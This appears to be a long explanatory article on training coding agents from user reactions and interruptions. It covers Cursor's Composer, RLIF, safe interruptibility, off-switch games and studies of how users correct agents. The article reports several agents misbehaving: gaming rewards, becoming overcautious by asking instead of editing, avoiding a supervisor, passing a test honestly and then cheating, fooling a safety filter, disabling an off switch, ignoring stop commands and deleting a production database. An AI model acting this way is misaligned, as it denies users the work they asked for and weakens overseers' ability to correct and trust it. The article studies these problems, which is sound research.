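Asking is often right. In the password-reset session, a question about renaming the login functions would have spared the programmer an undo. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous and to be less eager to edit, so the first effects of this change may well have been improvements. But the reward kept favoring more questions, however many Composer already asked. Jackson and colleagues write that, without intervention, the rate of editing falls "precipitously".

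They attribute this to a quirk in the reward function but don't describe it. A reward function that compared each edit with the average edit, for example, would have this effect. Suppose a model makes three kinds of edit equally often, and users like them 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. The average is 70%, so the model learns to ask a question instead of making the first kind. The average of the remaining two is 80%, so the 70% edits are now below average, and after another round only the safest edits are left.

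The published A/B measures could have missed this or even improved because of it. For example, an agent might make 100 edits in response to 100 requests, with 70 of them persisting. If it instead asks a question in the 40 riskiest cases, where 20 of the edits would have persisted, it makes 60 edits and 50 persist. If Cursor measures persistence as a share of the edits made, the figure rises from 70% to 83%, even though users have 20 fewer useful edits, at least until they answer the questions. Dissatisfied messages might also fall, since users have less code to complain about.

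Cursor noticed the problem because it tracks Composer's edit percentage over time. It changed the reward function to stabilise the agent's behaviour, but hasn't published the new formula. An obvious remedy is to penalise the agent for each question, but the size of the penalty is hard to set. If a liked edit scores +1, a disliked edit −1 and a question −k, editing has a higher expected reward than asking when the chance of success is above (1 − k)/2. With no penalty, that threshold is 50%. A penalty of 0.6 lowers it to 20%, so the agent would make an edit even if there were almost an 80% chance that the user would dislike it.

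Cursor now tests for errors in both directions. Its research team describes one evaluation of how Composer 2 handles ambiguous requests and another of whether it leaves the code alone when the user has only asked a question. Robinson (2026), who works on model behaviour at Cursor, describes further tests in the conference talk *Recursive Model Improvement*. These cover when an agent should push back and when it should trust a user who has confirmed a decision. Robinson calls this a fine line, on which users' preferences differ.

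### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues draw an optimistic lesson from the two failures. They argue that reward hacking is easier to catch in live training, even though the risk is greater because the model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects and scores reactions. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and there is no check on it outside the benchmark. Real users, in their view, will object because they are trying to get something done, and their objections alert the company to each attempted hack.

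This argument has some merit. A simulation may reward tricks that would fail with a real person, and Cassano says that Composer can sometimes detect that a session is simulated and then behaves differently than in production. Live training has no such gap between simulation and real use. Few users will put up for long with an agent that can't run a command or keeps asking questions.

Yet neither failure was discovered in quite the way the argument implies. A user who got nothing from a broken tool call may have been annoyed, but that couldn't lower the reward because Cursor had discarded the example. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the habit of making broken tool calls. They found the excess of questions by monitoring the edit rate, and they don't mention complaints. Both problems mattered because they affected real users, but engineers still had to look beyond the reward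 to find them.

The argument is much weaker for mistakes that users don't see. Nobody reports a bug in the reset link on the day the agent writes it, and the link counts as a success on every user measure that Cursor reports. Jackson and colleagues make their claim conditional on a reward that "truly captures what users want". The programmer wanted a secure reset, but the log contains only a reaction to a link that worked once. A simulation with a good test protects against this defect better than positive user reactions do, however many there are.

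Developers can also check how a model earned its score in simulation. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted features from working programs and rewarded the model for rebuilding them. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor caught both with AI-based monitoring tools that examined how the model had reached its result.

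In both of Composer's failures during live training, the agent avoided work that users might have reacted badly to. Neither failure involved writing code with faults that were harder to notice. Cursor has published no defect counts from before and after live training that would show whether this also happened.

### Later accounts

Cursor's later publications deal mostly with simulated tasks and contain no new A/B figures for live training. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, up from 44.2% for Composer 1.5, but Cursor's research team attributes the gain to further training on code and reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. That training had side effects. The model started to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments, and at one point it stopped using any tool except the terminal. The team found these problems through monitoring and says it adds rewards to correct such behaviour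 when necessary.

Robinson describes a less direct use of feedback, in which Cursor sorts users' thumbs ratings and comments by the weakness they reveal, then builds evaluations and harder training tasks around those weaknesses. An engineer can check whether a complaint was justified before it affects the model, but this method still misses defects that nobody reports. For a later model, Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* mentions trillions of tokens of data from real sessions between developers and agents, but doesn't specify whether users' reactions served as rewards.

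Other companies have used parts of the same approach. Cognition, which makes the Windsurf code editor, trained a bug-checking agent called SWE-check and adjusted its reward to fit how people behaved in internal trials, including how long they took to switch away from the agent after starting it. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that reinforcement learning had made a coding model overthink and verify its own work too much, and that Cognition was giving a small group of users early access to collect feedback on such behaviour. Training on this kind of feedback could remove useful checks along with wasteful ones, because users can feel the delay from a needless check but may never learn which check would have caught a silent defect.

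*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a way to avoid treating every user reaction as correct. Its data comes from senior engineers who used a coding assistant for their daily work at the company that developed the method. A judge model labels whether each reply shows that the engineer approved of the previous step, and separately labels whether that verdict was fair. A complaint about work that followed the instructions correctly can therefore count as negative but unreasonable. This deals with false corrections, but it could expose undeserved praise only if the judge detects a fault that a senior engineer missed.

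Composer's users mostly respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. They think feedback will be rarer but clearer, because people will judge a complete outcome. It will show more clearly whether the result appears to work, but someone who returns after three hours to a finished feature has not watched the agent make it and had no chance to stop it halfway.

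## Should an agent learn from being interrupted?

When a user stops an agent partway through a task, the developer has to decide what, if anything, the agent should learn from it. Robotics researchers often treat an interruption as evidence of a mistake and train the robot to need fewer interruptions. Some AI safety researchers argue that interruptions should not affect what the agent learns, because an agent trained to be stopped less often could learn to avoid the person who can stop it.

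### Interruptions as evidence of a mistake

Many robots learn by copying demonstrations. A small error can then take the robot into a position that no demonstration covered, where it makes a larger one. In DAgger, a well-known remedy, an expert provides the right action for the situations the robot gets into. In a version called HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong, and the robot learns to copy what the person did. The robot also learns any clumsiness in how the person handles the controls.

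Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, propose learning from the timing of the takeover instead. They reason that spotting a mistake is easier than correcting it well. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a car that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, but it should learn to avoid such situations.

RLIF gives a reward of −1 to the robot's last action before a takeover and 0 to every other action. In each round of training, the robot attempts the task while a person watches, takes over for a few steps if necessary, and hands back control. The software adds every step, including those the person controlled, to a dataset, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains on all of it. The algorithm estimates the total future reward that follows from each action, and Luo and colleagues discounted rewards by 1% for each step of delay. At that rate,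 a penalty five steps away still lowers an action's value by about 0.95, so the robot also learns to avoid the actions that led up to the takeover.

This reward contains nothing about the task itself, so the method depends on people stepping in mainly when the robot is doing badly. To test how much this matters, the team used two kinds of artificial supervisor in simulation. One stepped in at random. The other compared the robot's next action with its own at each step. It stepped in about 95% of the time when its own action was better by more than a set margin (its noticing rate) and about 5% of the time otherwise (its false correction rate), which made it far more attentive than the programmer in the password-reset session.

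The table shows results with the least skilled supervisors. The pen figures are success rates, and in the other two tasks a reference expert scores 100.

| Task | Supervisor's own level | RLIF, takeovers track mistakes | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

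When supervisors timed their takeovers well, the robots far outperformed them. Random takeovers produced much worse results, though the hopping robot still did fairly well, probably because its data started with recordings of an expert. RLIF's lead was smaller with skilled supervisors, and in one walking test a variant of HG-DAgger scored slightly higher than RLIF (113 to 109).

RLIF depends on how well the supervisor judges the robot's actions, and a supervisor who controls the robot badly can still judge them well. When Luo and colleagues kept the weakest supervisor for the walking task but used a worse judge to decide when it stepped in, the score fell from 103 to 67. With a very poor judge, it fell to 34.

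A person also supervised a real robot arm, which learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded in all 20 test attempts after six rounds, or about 20 minutes. After seven rounds, it could unfold a cloth 95% of the time. In the simulated pen task, takeovers became rarer as the success rate rose, even though success played no part in the reward. Fewer corrections did mean fewer mistakes here, but the supervisor missed little and the robot could not get out of the supervisor's sight.

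Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the trained robot can fall short of the best possible one. Take the shortfall of the supervisor's control or of the supervisor's judgement, whichever is smaller, and add

δε / (1 − γ)

where δ is the margin below which the supervisor lets a fault pass, ε measures how often the robot acts differently from the supervisor, and γ is the discount factor, here 0.99. The extra term is then 100δε. If the supervisor tolerates faults worth up to 0.01 each and the robot differs half the time, the loss could reach 0.5. Faults too small to provoke a takeover can add up over a long task, and nothing in the reward discourages them.

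Real people are also less consistent than the simulated supervisors. In *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two operators watched each of 100 videos of robot failures five times and marked when they would step in. More than half of each operator's marks shifted by over a third of a second between viewings, and 13% of one operator's marks shifted by more than 3.3 seconds. The arm in the peg experiment acted ten times a second, so a 3.3-second delay would put the −1 about 33 actions too late.

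GAINS keeps the penalty for interruptions but adds a reward of +10 for completing the task. It also estimates the range of outcomes that could follow each action, not just the average, and during training the robot picks the action whose worst outcomes are least bad. This steers it away from likely takeovers. Its success rate was 22% higher than RLIF's. The robot also can't earn the +10 just by avoiding takeovers, a benefit of the task reward that Zhang and colleagues don't emphasise.

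*ROVE* (2026), a project by XPENG Robotics and three universities, applies the idea to humanoid robots, which are so hard to control remotely that even skilled operators hesitate or pull the robot's hand back when they take over. Robots that copied the takeovers did worse than robots trained on demonstrations alone. *ROVE* therefore places the penalty where the operator starts to make steady progress, so that the fumbling before it doesn't count as part of a good recovery. Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% for erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% for putting bread in a toaster. As with the peg, anyone watching can see whether the robot has succeeded, which is often not possible with code.

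### Keeping interruptions out of what the agent learns

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and takes it inside. Carrying boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it outside. The lost reward is enough to teach it this, without any explicit penalty for being shut down.

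Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the training data is likely to introduce its own bias, much as discarding broken tool calls did for Composer. They want an agent to be safely interruptible, meaning that it ends up acting as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, no matter how often people have done so.

The following example shows how much depends on the learning rule. A warehouse robot has to take a box to the loading bay. It gains 10 points for delivery and loses 1 for each step. The corridor takes three steps, but a supervisor there stops the robot after the second step on half of its trips, ending the trip. The back route takes six steps and is unsupervised. Without interruptions, the corridor is worth 10 − 3 = 7 points and the back route 10 − 6 = 4.

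Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate the future reward of each action. After every step, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ the new situation, and Q the current estimate. Q-learning uses the best action a′ available in the new situation, whether or not the robot takes it, while Sarsa uses the action that comes next. Setting γ to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple and means that later rewards count in full.

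After two steps in the corridor, walking on is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and stopping is worth 0. Q-learning always uses the 9, even when the supervisor has just pressed the button, so it values the corridor at −2 + 9 = 7. Sarsa uses 9 on half the trips and 0 on the others, so it values the corridor at −2 + 4.5 = 2.5. That is less than the 4 for going round the back, so the Sarsa robot learns to avoid the supervisor.

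The table adds a penalty for interruptions, with and without a task reward. It also adds a second case in which the supervisor stops only 20% of trips.

| Rule | Corridor, 50% of trips stopped | Corridor, 20% stopped | Back route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, task reward | 7 | 7 | 4 | Corridor in both cases |
| Sarsa, task reward | 2.5 | 5.2 | 4 | Back route at 50%, corridor at 20% |
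| Sarsa, task reward and −1 per stop | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4 | Back route at 50%, corridor at 20% |
| RLIF's reward, −1 per stop and nothing else | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | Back route in both cases |

With the task reward alone, the Sarsa robot avoids the corridor once the supervisor stops more than a third of its trips. The extra penalty lowers that threshold only slightly, to 30%. Under RLIF's reward, any chance of being stopped is enough to make the robot avoid the corridor. The robot gains from the detour only because nobody is watching the back route. The supervisors in RLIF's well-timed simulations would have prevented this, because they watched every step and would also have stepped in on a wasteful detour.

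Whether the detour is a fault depends on why the supervisor presses the button. If the robot keeps nearly hitting people in the corridor, it should learn to go round the back, but the Q-learning robot never will. Orseau and Armstrong set this possibility aside by assuming that the designers have written a correct reward for the task, so the robot has nothing to learn from an interruption. RLIF has no task reward, so the agent has to learn everything from interruptions. Developers train on user corrections largely because they lack a complete reward for good work, which makes it hard to ignore interruptions altogether. But some interruptions have little to do with the quality of the agent's work, as when participants in Guo and colleagues' web study took over to choose a brand of toothpaste.

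Safe interruptibility also has technical limits. The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely often, which it can't do if the button always works. Orseau and Armstrong therefore make the button fail at random, but less often over time. In one of their schedules, with its constant set to 1, the button still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps, though a smaller constant lowers that rate.

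They leave open whether methods that adjust the policy directly, such as policy gradient, can easily be made safe in this sense. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, classes both policy gradient and Sarsa as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes helps. The warehouse example shows why, since trips through the corridor earned 2.5 on average and trips round the back earned 4.

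### Agents whose actions are overridden

Whether an agent learns from being overridden depends on whether its algorithm's calculation includes the override. Researchers had instead explained why Sarsa learns from overrides and Q-learning ignores them by the data each method uses. Sarsa is on-policy, meaning that it evaluates the behaviour the agent actually follows, while Q-learning can learn about the best behaviour from data produced by another policy. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this explanation is wrong by analysing virtual Sarsa, a variant that replaces the overridden action in its update with one drawn from the agent's own policy. Virtual Sarsa is still on-policy, yet it ignores overrides just as Q-learning does.

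Methods that keep whatever earns the most reward fully account for overrides. One of these is evolution strategies, which tries random variations of a policy and moves towards those that score best. Langlois and Everitt compared it with the other algorithms in a small world where the agent can work in a simulation or on a real task. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 on the real task, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either case. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

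| Algorithm | Where it works | What it does in the simulation | What it does for real | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | For real | Cheats | Tries to cheat, and the supervisor aborts the task | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | In the simulation | Cheats | Would cheat | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | For real | Works honestly | Cheats | 3 |

Each algorithm learned the same strategy in all 100 of its training runs. Sarsa avoided the supervised task, much like the robot on the back route. Evolution strategies produced an agent that behaves well in the supervisor's test and cheats afterwards. Random variation and selection were enough to find this strategy, without anyone programming a plan to deceive the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt prefer the agents that earned the least reward, because those agents' failures make the flaw in the reward obvious.

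The experiment's world has only three situations, so it can't show how readily a large model would find such a strategy. But Langlois and Everitt cite a case with a less artificial safeguard, in which Saunders and colleagues trained a filter to block an agent's dangerous actions and the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter.

Ignoring overrides also has a drawback. In one of the *Gridworlds* tests, an agent can take a longer path to a button that disables its off switch. In another, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Those trained with ordinary Sarsa or evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. In both tests, something replaces the action the agent chose, and the algorithm gets no data that distinguishes the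 safeguard from the damage.

### An agent that is unsure of its goal

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) offers a middle position in which the agent learns from being stopped but has no reason to avoid it. The agent aims to benefit the person but is uncertain what would do so. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

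Take the database command from the password-reset session. Suppose the agent estimates an 80% chance that running it is worth +10 to the programmer and a 20% chance that it does damage worth −20. Running it at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the programmer knows which case it is and stops only a harmful command, waiting is worth 8. The general formula for the gain from waiting is

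Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) )

where U is the value of the action to the person. The first term is the benefit that the agent would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Here they are 8 and 4, so waiting gains 4 over the next best choice. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

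The same reasoning changes the result in the warehouse example. Suppose the supervisor stops the robot only when it is carrying the wrong box, which happens on half the trips, and that delivering a wrong box is worth −10. The corridor is still worth 2.5, but the back route now averages −6 because every wrong box is delivered, so a robot that values what the supervisor values takes the corridor.

This result assumes that asking has no drawbacks and that the person knows whether the action is good and decides accordingly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. In the database example, if the programmer is as likely to block a good command as to allow a bad one, waiting is the best choice as long as the chance of error is below a third. If the agent is 99% sure that the command is good, the limit falls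 to about 2%. A confident agent that thinks its user is careless has a reason to bypass the user. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error. Designers can't solve the problem by making the agent doubt everything, because an agent with more doubt than the evidence warrants is less useful.

The main objection is that the agent's uncertainty has to be of the right kind. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers an agent that is uncertain about one aspect of what people want. There is a 10% chance that the formula relating this aspect to people's benefit contains a programming error, a reversed sign. In half of the faulty cases, the agent does damage worth −50. It takes the shutdown instruction into account, but the faulty formula makes continuing look better whatever the person says.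 These cases lower the average outcome by 2.5, more than the 2 that the best possible outcome is worth. An off switch is most necessary when the designers have made a mistake they don't know about, and this mistake also removes the agent's reason to obey.

Wiring the agent to shut down on command fixes this example, but a faulty agent will avoid the place where the command works once it has a route around it. Carey also tries rewarding the agent for shutting down. A large bonus makes even a sound agent shut down when nobody wants it to. A bonus that exactly replaces the lost reward works if the detour slightly lowers the agent's reward and fails if the detour slightly raises it.

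A further problem arises when each side knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files, written for either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. Only the user knows which version is running, and only the assistant knows which one the code is for. Code for the old version does no harm on the new one, but code for the new version crashes the old one. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the average score is 1, because a user on the old version can't tell which kind of code it is and has to refuse. If the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average score is 1.75.

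Even an agent with exactly the user's goals, working for a perfectly rational user, may do best by acting without permission. If the agent can tell the user everything it knows, the user can safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the best strategy less deferential.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a design by Nayebi that ranks an agent's objectives in strict order instead of relying on uncertainty, and that provably meets formal criteria for accepting correction. It is unclear how any of these designs would carry over to a coding agent trained on user reactions. Such an agent has no explicit estimate of what benefits the user unless the developer builds one in. If an interruption lowers its reward, training pushes the agent to avoid interruptions, whether or not the user was right to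 step in.

### What is known about language-model agents

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 publicly reported incidents involving deployed chatbots and more autonomous agents. In 42 of them, somebody tried and failed to stop the system or transfer control to a person. Low-autonomy systems, where the user is involved in every exchange, account for 25 of the 42. Most often, these systems carried on or escalated despite the user's pushback. For example, the companion chatbot Replika continued making sexual advances to users who had rejected them.

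The other 17 incidents involved higher autonomy. In one, an alignment director at Meta watched an agent built on OpenClaw begin deleting her emails in bulk. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent kept going and had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the process.

None of this shows that training on interruptions caused the failures. The incident reports describe what the systems did, not which rewards their developers used, and there are simpler explanations. A model treats a stop command typed into a chat as one instruction among several, and the command may not reach a process that is already running. The counts also depend on what people chose to report, so they don't show how common such failures are. Testing whether training was the cause would require comparing agents that differ only in whether an interruption lowers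 their reward.

In another 60 incidents, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it, and 54 of these involved higher autonomy. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent in Cursor that deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. An agent that finishes before its user can react escapes interruption without having to resist or avoid the user. Under a reward that only penalises interruptions, the deletion would score 0, the same as flawless work.

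## What does it mean when a user makes no correction?

Much of what agents do draws no reaction, and a developer who trains on user behaviour has to decide what that silence is worth.

Suppose the programmer from the password-reset session asks the agent to move the shop's order emails to a new mail service, and the log shows no reaction to the result. The log would look the same in at least five cases. The work may have been right. The programmer may not have looked at it, or may have read it and missed a mistake. They may have found a mistake and fixed it themselves because that was faster than explaining it. Or they may have given up on the agent and written the code by hand.

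### What happened to work that nobody commented on

Public GitHub records let us separate some of these cases. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev et al., 2026) followed 7,581 pull requests that Copilot's cloud agent opened after a developer assigned it an issue. The agent responds only to comments that tag it by name, so the study counted each such comment from a developer as an intervention. By this measure, 58% of the pull requests had no human intervention. The approximate counts below are calculated from the study's reported percentages.

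| What developers did with the 4,376 pull requests without an intervention | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Merged the agent's work with no further commits or comments | 1,255 | 29% |
| Merged it after a discussion that changed nothing | 437 | 10% |
| Merged it after adding commits of their own | 1,037 | 24% |
| Closed it without merging | 1,647 | 38% |

Developers therefore merged only about 39% of these pull requests as the agent had left them, but the rest were not all failures. When the team read 20 pull requests closely, it found that developers' own commits sometimes removed a flaw and sometimes only resolved a conflict with other people's changes. One developer closed a pull request in which Copilot had edited 14 files, then solved the same problem by editing two. Another closed one and opened a replacement that contained all of Copilot's commits plus one more, so a developer can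 close a pull request and still approve of the code in it. A merge doesn't prove that the code was right, either. The two pull requests in the sample that were merged unchanged were typo fixes, which are easy to check.

Developers merged 78% of the pull requests in which they had intervened, compared with 62% of the others. In this data, a comment to the agent was a better sign than silence, probably because people tend to comment on work they think is worth saving. Sohail and colleagues report an association and don't claim that commenting caused the merges. A reward of −1 for a comment and 0 for silence would give a lower score to the work that developers merged more often.

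### How often users correct agents

SALT-NLP's SWE-chat collection, which now covers almost 18,000 sessions up to September 2026, suggests that users supervise agents much more actively. Users pushed back in 45.7% of the analysed turns with Claude Code and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%, or about half of the turns in total.

These figures are an imperfect measure of the agent's errors. A language model assigned the labels, and it agreed with human annotators on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases. It was also told to count a change of mind as a correction, such as a user deciding that the tests aren't needed after all. Errors go uncounted when a user walks away, because there is no message to classify. The logging software doesn't save a session if the user abandons the agent's output, so some of the worst sessions are missing. SALT-NLP calculates that the average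 success rating, 73 out of 100, would fall to 59 if a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned and deserved a zero.

SWE-chat also tracks which lines of code users kept. Of all the code that agents wrote, 59.4% survived into a commit, or 65.4% excluding lines that agents rewrote themselves. In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote over 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% in sessions where the person and the agent both contributed.

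A reward for retention would therefore favour the vibe-coded work. But when SALT-NLP scanned the commits with Semgrep, a program that searches code for known weaknesses, the vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 security problems per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for the jointly written ones. SALT-NLP notes that the higher survival rate may reflect better-targeted code or less scrutiny. The security figures fit less scrutiny better, but they aren't conclusive. People may choose vibe coding for different kinds of project, and two of Semgrep's rules produced nearly half of the findings.

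Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with around 10 sessions interrupt Claude Code in 5% of turns, while more experienced users do so in about 9%. Yet experienced users also let the agent act without asking permission far more often. New users approve every action automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, which rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action before it runs, so they have little to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks.

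An uninterrupted turn can mean that a beginner approved every step or that an expert was away from the screen. Its meaning also depends on the product's settings, because Claude Code asks for approval by default.

Fewer corrections can accompany better work. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Together, these results are more informative than the drop in interventions alone, although Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

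Ranking these products or groups of users by the published rates would be a mistake, because each rate is a share of something different.

| Figure | Share of what | What counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45.7% (SWE-chat) | User turns with Claude Code | Corrections, rejections and failure reports | Users who leave without a word |
| 5% to 9% (Anthropic) | Turns with Claude Code | Stopping the agent during its work | Complaints after it has finished |
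| 42% (Copilot) | Whole pull requests | At least one comment that tags the agent | Developers' own fixes, and closures without comment |
| 40.6% (SWE-chat) | Lines of code the agent wrote | Lines that never reached a commit | Faulty lines that users kept |

The correction rate can differ greatly depending on whether the developer counts turns or tasks. If each turn had an independent 45.7% chance of being corrected, only 16% of three-turn tasks would pass without a correction. The same users would then have a correction rate of 46% by turn and 84% by task.

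### How often people miss a fault

None of these records shows how many faults users overlooked, because nobody knows how many there were. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Looks Fine to Me* by planting the faults themselves. In a laboratory, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, two in each of three conditions. In one condition, the agent's first solution was correct. In another, it had a visible fault that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the third, it had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements but didn't make the checks fail. Participants had to pass the checks before handing in their work, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

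One task was to total each member's charges and subtract any refunds. The defective version ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants noticed and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). They fixed the refund error in 9 of 12 cases. In another task, the program wrongly merged back-to-back classes, and only 1 of 12 participants fixed the error.

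In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so asking users whether they are sure would do little to identify misses. Time spent on the task was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although they must have spent some of the extra time making the fix.

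In most of the misses, participants had done some checking. They relied on the compulsory checks alone in only 6 of the 71 tasks. In 23, they ran a generic check, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35, they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but five times they misread it, and four times they understood the problem but failed to fix it. One participant described running the tests and checks and assuming the solution was correct when both passed.

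More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. If an agent got 20 of every 100 tasks wrong, beginners would correct about three of the mistakes at these rates, and advanced programmers about 11. A reward based on corrections would make the agent look much better with beginners, who are the least able to judge its work.

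The timing of earlier failures may also matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, since the second figure comes from only six people. If the effect is real, a user's silence is weaker evidence that the work is correct after a run of good work than just after a mistake.

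A laboratory study of this size can't establish how often users of a real product would notice defects. The 39% depends on which defects the team chose, and it would have been very different with six tasks like the refunds or six like the classes. Participants also had no stake in the code, and one said in an interview that the tasks felt low-stakes and so didn't seem worth as much effort. People working on their own shop might check more carefully, or less carefully if they had 14 changed files to read instead of one function. They also wouldn't have the help these participants got halfway through, when the team showed them how their first three solutions had done. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects before that point and 51% afterwards, although practice may explain some of the improvement.

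### Silence as missing data

A user's reaction reaches the log only if the user has a view of the work and also acts on it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, express this as

Y = Y* · T

In one example, a chatbot's developer can see whether a user copied an answer, but not whether the user liked it. A user who didn't copy the answer may have disliked it, or may have liked it but had no reason to copy it. People often copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy a friendly reply, however much they enjoyed it. A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as bad will therefore undervalue friendly replies.

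With corrections, the error runs the other way, because silence now looks like approval. Let p be the probability that a user disapproves of a piece of work, and t the probability that a disapproving user corrects it. The log then shows a correction with probability pt. If a correction earns −1 and silence earns +1, the average reward is 1 − 2pt, whereas a reward based on what users thought would average 1 − 2p. Treating silence as approval inflates the reward by

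2p(1 − t)

The inflation is greatest for work that users often dislike and seldom correct. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Small edit to a visible page | Large reorganisation of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Users who disapprove (p) | 30% | 50% |
| Disapproving users who correct it (t) | 90% | 40% |
| Corrections in the log (pt) | 27% | 20% |
| Average reward if silence counts as approval | 0.46 | 0.60 |
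| Average reward based on users' views | 0.40 | 0 |

Training on this log would push the agent towards large reorganisations, which its users like less. If disapproving users were equally likely to make a correction in both cases, the log would understate the difference between the two kinds of work but still rank the small edit higher, as the users do. The ranking is wrong because some kinds of work take more effort to correct than others.

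Wang and colleagues' remedy, ImplicitRM, estimates both factors and divides each silent case between the possible explanations. Applied to corrections, the probability that a silent user disapproved is

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

For the large reorganisation, the probability that a silent user disapproves is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.8, or 37.5%. Out of 100 reorganisations, 20 draw a correction and 80 don't. Counting 37.5% of those 80 as disapproval adds 30 cases to the 20 corrections, which gives the correct total of 50. For the small edit, the probability is only 4%, so silence there is close to approval.

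In practice, the developer doesn't know p or t. ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a language model, one to estimate whether the user liked an answer and the other whether the user would act. It uses their estimates to divide up the silent cases, updates both networks to fit the result, and repeats.

To test this, Wang and colleagues took three collections of answers with explicit ratings, one of them rated by an AI model. They treated the ratings as users' views and simulated users who acted on only some of them. They measured how well each method recovered the original ratings, using a score (R²) that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Treating silence as dislike scored 0.12, 0.15 and 0.55 on the three collections, while ImplicitRM scored 0.31, 0.52 and 0.79. ImplicitRM helped most when feedback was scarce. On one collection, its lead was about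 0.65 when 10% of satisfied users acted and 0.10 when 90% did. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users ever press a thumbs button, so scarce feedback is also the realistic case for ratings.

### When the adjustment fails

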